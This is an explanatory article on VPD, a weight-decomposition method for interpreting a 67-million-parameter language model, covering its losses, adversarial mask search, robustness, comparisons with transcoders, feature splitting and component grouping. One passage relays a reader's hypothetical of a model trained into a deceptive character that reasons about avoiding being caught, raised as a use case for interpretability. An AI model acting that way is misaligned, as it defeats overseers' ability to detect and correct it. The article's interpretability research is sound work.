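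The importance loss again adds up $g^p$ over all subcomponents, but VPD lowers the exponent $p$ steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 during training. One subcomponent of importance 1 always adds 1 to the loss, while ten of importance 0.1 together add 0.1 when $p=2$ and about 4 when $p=0.4$. Early in training, many subcomponents can therefore have a small importance without adding much to the loss, which makes the problem easier to optimise. Later, the loss comes closer to counting the subcomponents with nonzero importance, and training pushes the small values to zero.

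VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Keep the output unchanged under the most damaging masks the search finds | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Keep the output unchanged under typical masks, and stop training from stalling early | 0.5 |
| Importance | Make each token need as few subcomponents as possible | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Discourage subcomponents that combine unrelated functions, by charging extra for those that many tokens need | 0.0001 |
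| Delta size | Make the subcomponents add up to the original weights with little left over | 10,000,000 |

The loss weights look so different mainly because the losses have different scales. The delta loss is an average squared error per parameter, and it ended at 0.0000024, while the importance loss is a sum over thousands of subcomponents. The result was fairly insensitive to the delta weight but very sensitive to the importance weight. Setting the importance weight too high makes reconstruction poor, and setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active at once.

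Both reconstruction losses use KL divergence to compare the masked model's predictions with the target model's. At each step, VPD masks a random selection of the 24 matrices, from one to all of them, and leaves any others intact. This replaces SPD's separate loss for masking one layer at a time, which would have required an extra run of the model for every matrix.

Training took 400,000 steps, each on 64 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of about 13 billion tokens. The passages came from the Pile, a large public collection of texts. The researchers had trained the target model on the same collection, using four times as many tokens.

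### The search for damaging masks

The adversary in VPD is an optimisation procedure that adjusts the sources. It runs the masked model and computes how the KL divergence would change if each source rose slightly. It then moves each source in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping every value between 0 and 1. This is gradient ascent, the reverse of the gradient descent that trains the decomposition. The adversary controls the delta components in the same way.

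Training can reduce the damage from a mask in two ways. The predictor can raise the importance of the subcomponents responsible, which limits how far the adversary can weaken them. For the cancelling pair, this would mean raising both importances to about 1, which increases the importance loss. Or the read and write directions can change so that the subcomponents no longer affect the output on that input. The search therefore tests the subcomponents and the predictor together, as Goodfire points out in its summary.

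A thorough search at every step would be too slow, so the adversary adjusts its sources only three times per step and carries them over to the next. Each subcomponent has a separate source at each of the 512 positions in each of the 64 passages, about 1.3 billion in all. The source for the twentieth token of the fifth passage, for example, applies to the twentieth token of a new passage in the next batch. The search can therefore build up over many batches.

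Bushnaq and colleagues admit that this shortcut is not guaranteed to work. The sources might get stuck at values that no longer do much damage, making the adversarial loss misleadingly low. To evaluate a finished decomposition, they start a fresh search on each batch and use more steps, with each subcomponent having one source for all the passages in the batch. The language model's decomposition withstands about 20 steps moderately well, but not 160.

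The researchers call the search method "relatively primitive". It tests a decomposition only against the combinations of ablations it can find. Better search methods might make training more effective, but they might also reveal weaknesses in decompositions that now seem sound.

### Why the masks must be shared across inputs

If the adversary were unrestricted, the test would reject decompositions that most researchers would want to accept. In theoretical models of superposition, a network can contain more circuits (groups of weights that together perform one computation) than it has neurons. Each input uses only a few circuits, but the others still add a little noise to the output.

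Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01 from a score, with random signs. Most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}\approx0.3$ in either direction. If an adversary removes every circuit with a negative contribution, the remaining 500 or so add about 5 in total. The strict definition would then count the idle circuits as important, and no short list of active pieces could describe the input.

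On a single input, these circuits look just like the 200 subcomponents whose effects cancelled in the earlier example. On a different input, the signs of the noise change, so the 500 circuits that the adversary kept no longer all shift the score in the same direction, and their effects typically sum to only about 0.2. If the same mask is used for 128 inputs with independent noise, even the best mask raises the score by only about 0.35 on average. By contrast, if the 200 subcomponents have the same effects on every input, a single mask can shift the score by 5 on all of them.

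Sharing masks across inputs makes the adversary rely on systematic faults. Ideally, Bushnaq and colleagues would use the same sources for the whole dataset, but this would take too much computation. In evaluation, they instead use the same sources for all the passages in a batch. In training, each passage has its own sources, but these carry over from batch to batch and change by only a few hundredths at each step, so they have little time to adapt to the noise in any one passage.

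The researchers defend the restriction with an example from editing. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might switch off the subcomponents that matter only in biological texts. This choice is very unlikely to also line up the noise on a text about something else, and if it did, it would affect only that text. But if the decomposition has a systematic fault, the same edit could change the model's behaviour on many unrelated texts. A mask that causes errors across many texts is therefore a more realistic warning than one that ruins a single prediction.

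The researchers concede that idle circuits play some part in computing the output, so a description that leaves them out is only mostly faithful. They accept this small loss of accuracy to get a much shorter description. At present, the predicted importances are close to all-or-nothing. The researchers suggest training the predictor to rate each subcomponent on a scale instead, so that a user could choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

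### Combining explanations of single inputs

A decomposition first explains how the model processes individual inputs. It might list a few dozen subcomponents that the model needs to close a bracket in one sentence, and another few dozen that it needs to choose a pronoun in another. Bushnaq and colleagues want to combine such lists into explanations of whole behaviours, and eventually of the whole model, which robustness to ablation is meant to make possible.

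Let $S_1$ be the subcomponents that matter for input $x_1$, and $S_2$ those that matter for $x_2$. If the model works with $S_1$ alone on the first input, it should also work when someone adds everything in $S_2$:

$$f(x_1\,|\,S_1)\approx f(x_1\,|\,S_1\cup S_2)$$

The same should hold for the second input. A single set of weights, made from both lists, would then handle both sentences.

The cancelling pair shows how this can fail. Suppose the decomposition wrongly leaves both subcomponents off the list of important ones for the first input, while the second input needs the one that adds 5 but not the one that subtracts 5. Each list works on its own input. But the combined list includes only the subcomponent that adds 5, so the score on the first input is 5 too high.

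Requiring the output to stay the same under every permitted mask would prevent this. On the first input, using the combined list switches on some unimportant subcomponents and leaves the other unimportant ones off, which is one of the permitted masks. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a separate piece memorised for each training input.

Combining lists is riskiest when the combined list is of intermediate length. A list meant to explain everything the model does with brackets, for example, includes many subcomponents that any one sentence doesn't need, but leaves out others that might have cancelled their effects. A list that covers enough inputs is less risky because it includes nearly every subcomponent, so the resulting weights are almost those of the original model.

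### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues write that they do not know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations, or whether their decomposition has enough. With too little, the combined explanations may fail, but requiring too much may rule out short descriptions that are good enough for any practical purpose, as the idle circuits illustrate.

Their provisional answer is to ask which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on which texts. A decomposition would be robust enough if those ablations are unlikely to be harmful. If an edit goes wrong on a few inputs but works as expected on nearly all the others, they consider the damage limited.

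This standard suits editing better than explaining the whole model. An editor can test the one combination of subcomponents that the edit requires, but someone combining thousands of explanations cannot test every combination and needs some assurance about the untested ones. To narrow this gap, the researchers suggest directing the adversary towards sums of subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the same batch. These sums resemble the combined lists, so the search would concentrate on the masks that matter for combining explanations instead of all possible masks.

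VPD may also be stricter than necessary because it tests subcomponents one by one and groups them into components only afterwards. If both members of the cancelling pair belong to the same component, a researcher who works with whole components would always remove them together, and the output would stay the same. VPD still counts both as important because the adversary can remove either one alone. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes problems in practice. If it does, future methods could form the groups during training and apply one mask to each group.

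A reader raised a different concern in the online discussion of VPD. The method looks for components that matter on only a small share of tokens, but the circuits most worth understanding may be active much more often. The reader gave the example of a model trained into a deceptive character, which might often reason about how to avoid being caught even if such reasoning was rare in the original training text.

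One of the researchers replied that VPD can find subcomponents that nearly every token needs, and cited a pair in one attention layer that makes tokens attend to the previous token. VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them. If the circuits are used often but not always together, separating them should lower the training loss, though the researcher did not know whether training would find the separation in practice. The pair shows that VPD can recover a single computation that is almost always active, which is easier than separating several such computations.

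## How well the components reproduce a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents for the 67-million-parameter model, and about 10,000 were in use by the end of training. They count a subcomponent as in use if its causal importance, averaged over many tokens, is above one millionth. The rest are spare capacity, and giving VPD more subcomponents hardly increased the number in use.

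On an average token, 205 subcomponents have an importance above zero, about 2% of those in use. The first layer has 3,709 subcomponents in use, and the second has 848. The last layer has the most with an importance above zero per token, 92 on average, and the second has the fewest, 19.

The 205 subcomponents are spread over 24 matrices, so each matrix has between eight and nine on average. Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, so a standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition might need 768 pieces to rebuild it. The 205 subcomponents contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, depending on how many are in the larger MLP matrices, while the full matrices contain 28 million. But each token needs a different selection of subcomponents, so this doesn't mean the whole model could be shrunk to that size.

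### Predictions under different masks

A short list of subcomponents is useful only if those subcomponents reproduce what the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this on text kept out of training, using several rules for setting the masks. They left out the delta components each time, so the subcomponents had to reproduce the model's behaviour without them.

| Masks | Cross-entropy (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
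|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With every subcomponent on, only the delta components are missing and the loss is 0.01 nats, so the subcomponents add up almost exactly to the original weights. Removing the unimportant subcomponents completely is a harder test than weakening them at random. It raises the cross-entropy to 2.94, equivalent to giving the correct token a one-in-nineteen chance every time, compared with one in fifteen for the original model.

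Dropping the subcomponents with an importance between 0 and 0.1 raises the loss by only another 0.01 nats, so they contribute very little. Using the predicted importances as masks raises the loss more, because it weakens every subcomponent with an importance below 1.

VPD deliberately doesn't train for any of the last four rules in the table, so its gap of 0.23 nats is more informative than a smaller gap from a method that trains on this test.

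The last column, pretraining compute recovered, converts cross-entropy into training time. It is the share of the original training run that the target model needed to reach the same cross-entropy. The run had 100,000 steps, so 82.4% is about 82,000 steps and 11.8% is about 12,000. The percentage drops so sharply because a language model improves quickly at first and then very slowly. The last 18% of the run lowered the target model's cross-entropy by only about 0.01 nats, and the last 88% lowered it by 0.23.

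A figure of 11.8% means that the subcomponents' error is as large as the model's improvement over the last 88% of its training. This is a large error if the aim is to explain the model's subtler abilities, but it doesn't mean that the subcomponents miss 88% of what the model does.

The researchers know of only one other decomposition with a published figure of this kind, the 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer. VPD recovers between 8% and 27% while replacing all 24 matrices. The researchers warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency. If a model trains long after its progress has slowed, the same error in nats lowers the recovered percentage more. GPT-4 is also so much larger that the two results are weak evidence of which method is better.

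Similar predictions could still come from different internal computations, so the researchers also compared hidden activations under random masks and found a mean squared error of 0.41. A version of VPD trained directly on this error reached 0.33, so the standard version does nearly as well without that training. The researchers don't aim for a perfect match, because some of the model's internal activity is interference between features that has no effect on its predictions.

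### How far the search can push it

None of these tests looks for the most damaging masks. To find them, Bushnaq and colleagues ran a fresh adversarial search on a batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens. The KL divergence from the original model grew quickly with the number of search steps:

| Search steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

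The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens. A model that gave every token the same probability would diverge from the original by at most the natural logarithm of 50,277, or about 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than this uniform model because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. After 20 steps, the damage is much milder, and the researchers were surprised that the generated text is not complete nonsense. They attribute this to the limits on the adversary, which can weaken only subcomponents that the predictor rates as less than fully important.

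These results show that "unimportant" cannot be taken literally. The adversary can do severe damage by removing some sets of subcomponents that the predictor marks as unnecessary while keeping others. Random interference probably does not explain all of the damage, because the search had to find one setting that works across 128 passages. Applying that setting to new passages would show how much of the damage comes from a systematic fault and how much from tuning to the particular batch.

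The results for ordinary ablations remain valid. Removing all the unimportant subcomponents worsens the model's predictions by 0.23 nats, and weakening them at random worsens them by 0.13. The poor robustness matters most for combined explanations of whole behaviours, which rely on ablations that nobody has tested. The researchers list the poor robustness as a limitation and think much higher robustness is achievable.

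### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders also describe each token with a short list of active units, so one can compare how well each method predicts text with a list of the same length. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP, and cross-layer transcoders. These had about 4,000 or 32,000 features, with an average of between 8 and 64 active per token. They then replaced all four MLPs of the target model at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose.

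The units are not alike, so the researchers counted them in three ways:

- **Active units per module.** This is the number of active features in a transcoder, or of active subcomponents in a weight matrix.
- **Active units per MLP output.** This count includes both of the matrices that VPD decomposes in each MLP, and the features from earlier layers that a cross-layer transcoder uses.
- **Active parameters.** A feature of a per-layer transcoder has 1,536 numbers in its two directions, while a VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840. A cross-layer feature that writes to all four layers also has 3,840.

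On all three counts, VPD raised cross-entropy less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units or parameters. But the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to match the output of each MLP, while VPD is trained to match the model's final predictions. The comparison measures predictions, so it favoured VPD.

The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to match the final predictions too. They had to decide whether to give each transcoder the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. They could also replace only one MLP at a time. Transcoders that imitated the MLPs perfectly would do equally well in all three settings.

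VPD no longer outperformed the best per-layer transcoders when the transcoders ran on the same kind of input they were trained on. Transcoders trained and run on the original activations raised the cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 nats, and those trained and run on activations containing errors from earlier layers raised it by as little as 0.32. VPD raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42 nats in all three settings. This is more than the 0.23 nats in the test of the whole model, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

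The transcoders did much worse outside the setting they were trained in. Those trained on the original activations raised the cross-entropy by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when their inputs contained earlier errors, and those trained with errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 nats on the original activations. Transcoders trained one MLP at a time did better, raising the cross-entropy by 0.13 to 0.19 nats individually and by 0.56 to 0.99 nats when all four ran together.

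The researchers conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to correct for each other's errors instead of imitating the MLPs. VPD has less opportunity to do this, because it keeps the original network's structure and only removes parts of its weights. That is a good reason to prefer VPD for explaining the original model. However, the test somewhat favours VPD, because its training masks a random selection of matrices at each step and so covers situations like all three settings, while each transcoder was trained in only one. Training transcoders on a mixture of the settings would make the comparison fairer.

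### Differences between runs

If VPD finds the model's real mechanisms, one might expect it to find the same ones every time. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five random starting points. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs.

VPD's read directions had an average consistency of 0.52 and its write directions 0.48, compared with about 0.13 before training. Whole subcomponents, which match only if both directions do, averaged 0.28. Transcoders trained on final predictions were slightly less consistent than VPD's individual directions, at 0.44 for per-layer transcoders and 0.35 for cross-layer ones. Transcoders trained in the usual way were much more consistent, at 0.81 and 0.61 respectively.

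A subcomponent from one run often has no close counterpart in the next. The researchers are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If there are many, a description of one subcomponent can still be correct, but the list of 10,000 subcomponents is only one of several possible ways to divide the model.

### Larger models and independent checks

In a forum post about the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Evidence from larger models is less encouraging so far. Christensen and Smith used SPD on GPT-2 small and covered only two sentences.

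Cao and colleagues, at the University of Florida, tried VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They tested whether a language model could tell which of five text excerpts didn't belong to a component. It chose correctly 37% of the time for components from GPT-2 small, but only 20% and 22% of the time for those from the two larger models, where guessing would give 20%. They also tried to change a chosen feature in the matrix's output by removing components. On all three models, this was no more precise than removing the same number of components at random.

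The proposed explanation is that VPD learns only from the final predictions, which in a deep model are many layers away from the matrix. But adding a loss that compares the matrix's own output with the original raised the scores on the larger models only to 25% and 24%, so distance from the output can't be the whole problem.

These results raise doubts about whether VPD works on large models, but they don't settle the question. Cao and colleagues were comparing VPD with their own method. They trained on 2 billion tokens instead of 13 billion, decomposed one matrix at a time, and used different loss weights. Bushnaq and colleagues advise retuning the weight of the importance loss for every new model. Cao and colleagues did try an automatically adjusted weight and stricter thresholds for counting a component as active, and report that neither changed their conclusions.

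Their own method has decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, using 2 billion tokens and four GPUs. This decomposition is the larger one, but the problem is easier because the components don't have to add up to the original weights.

Goodfire has released the code, settings and training logs for the 67-million-parameter model, so other groups could repeat the work. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a study hosted by Goodfire, Mayner used the same model and kept the released training recipes. Mayner changed only how the subcomponents are grouped into components, so the study doesn't independently confirm the decomposition.

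### What a run costs

Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that rule, training the 67-million-parameter target model on 52 billion tokens took about $2\times10^{19}$ operations. Training the 540-million-parameter predictor of causal importance on 13 billion tokens took about $4\times10^{19}$. The predictor alone therefore took about twice as much compute to train as the model it helps to explain, and VPD also has to run the masked model about four times per step.

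This is practical for a model of 67 million parameters, but the same ratio would be a serious obstacle for a model that took months to train. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger predictor, and deeper ones may also need more adversarial steps. Researchers would also have to do trial runs, since the importance weight and the two learning rates usually need extensive tuning. Decomposing a model only on the kind of text that matters for a particular question might take much less compute, but it would leave many of the model's subcomponents undiscovered.

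## Broad and narrow components: what sets their size

A decomposition can reproduce a model's predictions well and still divide its weights in an unhelpful way. If the pieces are too narrow, one general mechanism is split into many pieces that each cover a few cases. If they are too broad, a single piece serves unrelated functions, so editing it to change one function also changes the others. Every subcomponent in SPD and VPD has rank one, but this doesn't prevent either mistake. The breadth of a subcomponent depends on the training losses, and the breadth of a component also depends on a setting that researchers choose.

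### When every input gets its own piece

Feature splitting is a well-known problem in sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A wider transcoder might replace one feature for opening brackets with separate features for brackets in code, mathematics and links. Each new feature can fit its own cases more closely, so the training loss falls, even if the model has only one mechanism for all three kinds of bracket. Goodfire notes that larger sparse autoencoders trained on the same model keep producing finer features and don't converge on a "true" decomposition. In the extreme case, a transcoder could memorise its training data by giving every input its own feature.

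Weights can be split in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition that works as a lookup table. For each training input $x$, someone makes up weights $\theta_x$ that produce the target model's output on $x$, and labels them important only on $x$. As with the specialist networks described earlier, a remainder labelled unimportant makes the pieces add up to the original weights, and each input needs only one piece. But someone could construct the pieces for the inputs from just a list of the target model's outputs, so these pieces reveal nothing about how the model works, and they are useless on new inputs.

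The lookup table fails once the output has to stay the same no matter which unimportant pieces are switched on. Suppose a layer passes on a two-dimensional signal unchanged, and its inputs point in 100 directions spread evenly over a half-circle. Two rank-one pieces are enough to describe the layer, but nearly every input needs both. A lookup-style decomposition instead has 100 pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes it back. Each input then needs only one piece, so this decomposition looks better by the number of active pieces alone.

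However, the 100 pieces add up to 50 times the original matrix, so the decomposition needs a remainder of −49 times the matrix to correct the sum. On any input, the remainder and the other 99 pieces count as unimportant. Random masks leave the 99 pieces at about half strength, which adds roughly 24.5 times the correct signal, while the remainder subtracts anything from 0 to 49 times the signal. The result can be about 25 times too large, or nearly as large with the opposite sign. Random masks therefore expose this fault without an adversarial search. The same reasoning explains why SPD used only two of its 20 subcomponents for the identity matrix in the toy network described earlier.

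In a forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues write that VPD does not seem to suffer from feature splitting "either in principle or in practice". The argument in principle depends on how robust the decomposition is, and the language model's decomposition breaks down under a long adversarial search. The argument therefore rules out gross splitting, but not milder splitting that does little damage under the masks used in training.

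### Giving VPD more subcomponents

To test the claim, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 67-million-parameter model with half, one, two and four times the usual 38,912 subcomponents. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. (The earlier figure of about 10,000 in use is based on average importance instead.) Reconstruction accuracy and the number of active subcomponents per token also stayed about the same, so VPD left the extra capacity unused. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their features, whether they had about 4,000 or about 32,000.

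To check whether the larger transcoders had split old features or found new ones, the researchers compared write directions between models of different sizes and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In a per-layer transcoder with 4,000 features, 57.0% of the features had more than one match in the 32,000-feature version. In the smallest VPD run, only 2.7% of the subcomponents had more than one match in the largest. Capacity grew eightfold in both comparisons, and thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar results.

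The 57% figure is good evidence that transcoders split features. The 2.7% figure is harder to interpret, because VPD's subcomponents often lack a close match even between runs of the same size, and this test counts a subcomponent with no match as unsplit. The constant number of active subcomponents is therefore stronger evidence that VPD avoids splitting. But it doesn't show that the subcomponents are the right size, since a method that always merged two functions would also use a constant number.

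The researchers saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks and a two-layer language model trained on simple stories. All of these models are small. Shi and colleagues note that demonstrations of parameter decomposition stop at about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude below the Gemma 2 models that have public collections of sparse autoencoder features.

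### When one piece does two jobs

Two functions can share a rank-one matrix if they have the same read direction or the same write direction. In this example they have the same write direction:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

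The input (4, 0, 0) needs only the left-hand piece, which produces (4, 4). The input (0, 4, 0) needs only the middle piece, which produces (−4, −4). The combined piece on the right gives the correct output in both cases. If the two kinds of input never occur together, each input needs exactly one piece whether the functions are separate or combined. The importance penalty is then the same either way, so training does not favour separating them.

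Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some VPD decompositions, where certain subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input matched the read direction strongly and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way. When the match is negative, the subcomponent writes the opposite of its write direction, and a later nonlinear function can treat the two signs very differently. But a subcomponent that responds to both signs isn't necessarily mixed. One value subcomponent in the second layer responds positively to function words such as "the" and negatively to content words, which could be a single distinction between two kinds of word.

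Mixing can involve more than two functions. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a network that stores many small circuits but runs only one on each input. Its layers consist of memory blocks, and each circuit has its own pair. The input starts in one block, and the circuit's weights transform it as it moves to the other and back. At each step, a code that identifies the circuit sends a huge negative signal to every block except the intended one. This silences the other blocks, so the construction has no error from interference.

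In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, layers of only 21 neurons hold 64 circuits with rank-one weights. The circuits form groups of eight that start from or end at exactly the same neurons. When eight circuits read from the same place and write to eight different places, their matrices share a read direction, so their sum is also a rank-one matrix. This matrix writes to all eight places at once, but the negative signals suppress seven of them, so the output is still correct.

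A decomposition could therefore use eight pieces, each covering eight circuits, even though 64 separate pieces would be easier to understand. Each input needs one piece in either case, so the importance penalty would be no lower with 64. The example is theoretical, and Gibson notes that the construction doesn't directly extend to inputs that need several circuits at once. But it shows that a piece can have the lowest possible rank and still contain much more than any one input needs.

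### Charging more for frequent use

VPD's frequency penalty breaks this tie by charging more per token for subcomponents that the model needs often. If a subcomponent has importance $g_t$ on token $t$ of a training batch, the charge is

$$\Big(\sum_t g_t^{\,p}\Big)\log_2\Big(1+\sum_t g_t^{\,p}\Big)$$

before VPD divides by the number of tokens in the batch. When every importance is either 0 or 1 and the model needs the subcomponent on $n$ tokens, the charge is simply $n\log_2(1+n)$.

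Suppose the model needs a mixed subcomponent on 512 tokens, half of them for one function and half for the other. The frequency penalty is $512\times\log_2 513$, or about 4,609. If each function has its own subcomponent, the model needs each one on 256 tokens, and the penalty falls to $2\times256\times\log_2 257$, or about 4,099. The importance penalty is 512 in both cases, so it favours neither arrangement.

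In the language model's decomposition, the frequency penalty has half the weight of the importance penalty. Measured in units of the importance penalty, using a subcomponent on one token adds a penalty of $1+\tfrac12\log_2(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the batch on which the model uses it. This is 1.5 if the model uses it on only one token and 8.5 if on all 32,768. In the example with 512 tokens, separating the functions lowers the total penalty by 9%, from about 2,817 to 2,561.

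The saving shrinks if some tokens need both functions, because those tokens are then penalised for two subcomponents. If 512 tokens need at least one of two equally common functions, the saving disappears once about 44 of them need both. The penalties therefore favour separating functions that rarely coincide, but allow some mixing of functions that coincide more often.

The formula doesn't take meaning into account, so it would also favour splitting a subcomponent for all opening brackets into one for round brackets and one for square brackets, provided that the model's activations keep the two kinds in separate directions and the ablations preserve the output. Such a split is correct if the model treats the two kinds of bracket differently; otherwise it is feature splitting. The ablation requirement limits these splits, and the capacity test showed no sign that they become more common when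 more subcomponents are available.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm with an argument about precision. Computers store weights with a limited number of bits, and the rounding error in a subcomponent affects the output on every token where that subcomponent matters. To keep the total error over a dataset below a fixed limit, a subcomponent that matters on more tokens must be stored more precisely, and the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. For example, if the damage on each token grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent that matters on four times as many tokens needs one more bit for each of its numbers.

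This argument supports the general shape of the penalty, but the researchers say they found it largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice. They recommend starting with a weight half that of the importance penalty, as in the language model, and warn that too low a weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents with more mixed functions. None of their comparison runs omitted the frequency penalty, so it is unclear how much it reduced mixing in the language model.

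### Grouping subcomponents into components

Some mechanisms need more than one subcomponent because they have a higher rank or extend over several matrices. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues left a general method for grouping them to future work. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues group the subcomponents after training with a version of the description-length argument behind APD. They count a group as important on a token if any of its subcomponents has an importance above 0.01, and look for the grouping with the lowest cost:

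$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. As in APD's formula, identifying a group takes $\log_2 k$ bits and each of its subcomponents adds $\alpha$.

The setting $\alpha$ trades off explaining a whole dataset against explaining a single input. A low $\alpha$ produces broad components, which suit a whole dataset because a short list of large, recurring groups of subcomponents makes it easier to see that the model handles different inputs in the same way. A high $\alpha$ produces narrow components, which suit a single input because small groups without irrelevant members leave fewer subcomponents to inspect.

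For two equally common subcomponents, let $q$ be the share of the tokens needing one that also need the other. If there are many groups, merging the two lowers the cost when

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With 10,000 groups, this gives the following thresholds:

| $\alpha$ | Merge if the subcomponents coincide on more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% of tokens |
| 10 | 60% of tokens |
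| 100 | 94% of tokens |

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It chooses each merge at random, with a strong preference for merges that lower the objective most, because always choosing the best one could lead to a poor grouping later. The best merge has about an 18% chance of being chosen, and the best five together have about 63%. Merging continues until one group is left. The researchers then go back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective and use the groups from that point as components.

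One of the resulting components has three subcomponents, one in the second layer's value matrix and two in the third layer's. All three matter mainly on left angle brackets. Another component has four subcomponents that respond to left angle brackets but also to left curly brackets, opening quotation marks and the start of links. This second component could be one general function for things that later need closing, or several functions that the grouping has combined. The cost formula cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it depends only on which subcomponents matter on which tokens.

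The procedure also misses mechanisms that work across token positions, because it counts only cases where subcomponents matter on the same token. An induction head, for example, uses a query subcomponent at the current token and a key subcomponent at an earlier one. If the two never matter on the same token, $q$ is zero and the rule never merges them, even though the induction head needs both. Also counting cases where subcomponents matter together at different positions could shorten the description further.

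Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and seldom used the groups in their analysis, because most subcomponents already made sense individually. Grouping also made the results of separate runs only slightly more similar, with an average similarity of 0.32 for whole components and 0.28 for single subcomponents.

### Is there one right size?

With a general measure of how simple a computation is, researchers could look for the split that makes every piece as simple as possible, but Bushnaq and colleagues say no such measure exists yet for subcomponents. VPD looks for a short description of the weights that each input needs, whereas the aim of interpretability is a short description of what the model computes with those weights, including the nonlinear steps. Low rank failed as a measure of simplicity for the mixed subcomponents. The frequency penalty addresses that case, but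 Bushnaq and colleagues expect that there may be others they haven't found.

Cao and colleagues tie the size of a component to the model's activations instead. Their method learns a list of activation features and one weight component for each feature, and it uses a component only when its feature is active. Researchers choose the number of features and how many may be active on an average token. In the comparison with VPD, they allowed 32 active features on an average token. In the odd-excerpt test described earlier, components for a matrix from Gemma-2-2B scored 62% with this method and 20%, the chance level, with VPD.

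The VPD components for that matrix were also active on much the same tokens. On average, two components were both active on 44% of the tokens where at least one was, compared with 3% for the other method. For two equally common components, a 44% overlap means that each is active on about 61% of the other's tokens. Such components are neither narrow pieces for different contexts, as in feature splitting, nor clearly separate functions. The earlier doubts about settings and training length also apply to this result.

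The method of Cao and colleagues has its own weakness on size. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output with all the inactive ones switched off, a requirement that a lookup table could also meet. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's ablation requirements but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. The score of 62% doesn't rule out splitting, since a component that responds only to one narrow kind of text would make the odd excerpt easy to spot.

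Bushnaq and colleagues' proposal to rate subcomponents on a scale would make the level of detail adjustable. Each subcomponent would have a cut-off, the level of accuracy at which a description needs to include it, and the longest description would recover the model's full performance. Thresholding the current importances offers only a narrow range of detail, because VPD doesn't train them for this purpose. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 closes only about a quarter of the cross-entropy gap between the decomposed model and the original.

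An adjustable cut-off would change how many subcomponents a description includes, but not how much each one does. Researchers can adjust component breadth separately through $\alpha$, and the merging procedure already passes through every stage from single subcomponents to one group containing them all. A broad grouping may be enough to explain a behaviour, while an edit may need narrower pieces to avoid off-target effects. The same choice arises when researchers try to remove German from the model by rescaling either sixteen subcomponents or one.

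## Labels: how components are named and how the names are checked

To choose which subcomponents to edit, researchers need to know what each one does. The language model's decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, so reading 30 excerpts for each would mean reading 300,000. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore had another language model write the labels. A label is a guess based on examples, so it can be wrong even when the subcomponent is a real part of the target model's computation.

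### How a language model writes a label

The researchers first run the target model on its training text and record where each subcomponent fires, meaning its causal importance is above 0.1. For each subcomponent, they randomly choose up to 30 of these positions and extract each one with up to 20 tokens on either side. They also count the tokens that appear where the subcomponent fires and the tokens the target model predicts next.

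Two rankings summarise these counts. Recall is the share of the firings that a token accounts for, so common words tend to rank high. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for how common a token $t$ is:

$$\text{PMI}(t)=\log_2\frac{P(t\,|\,\text{fires})}{P(t)}$$

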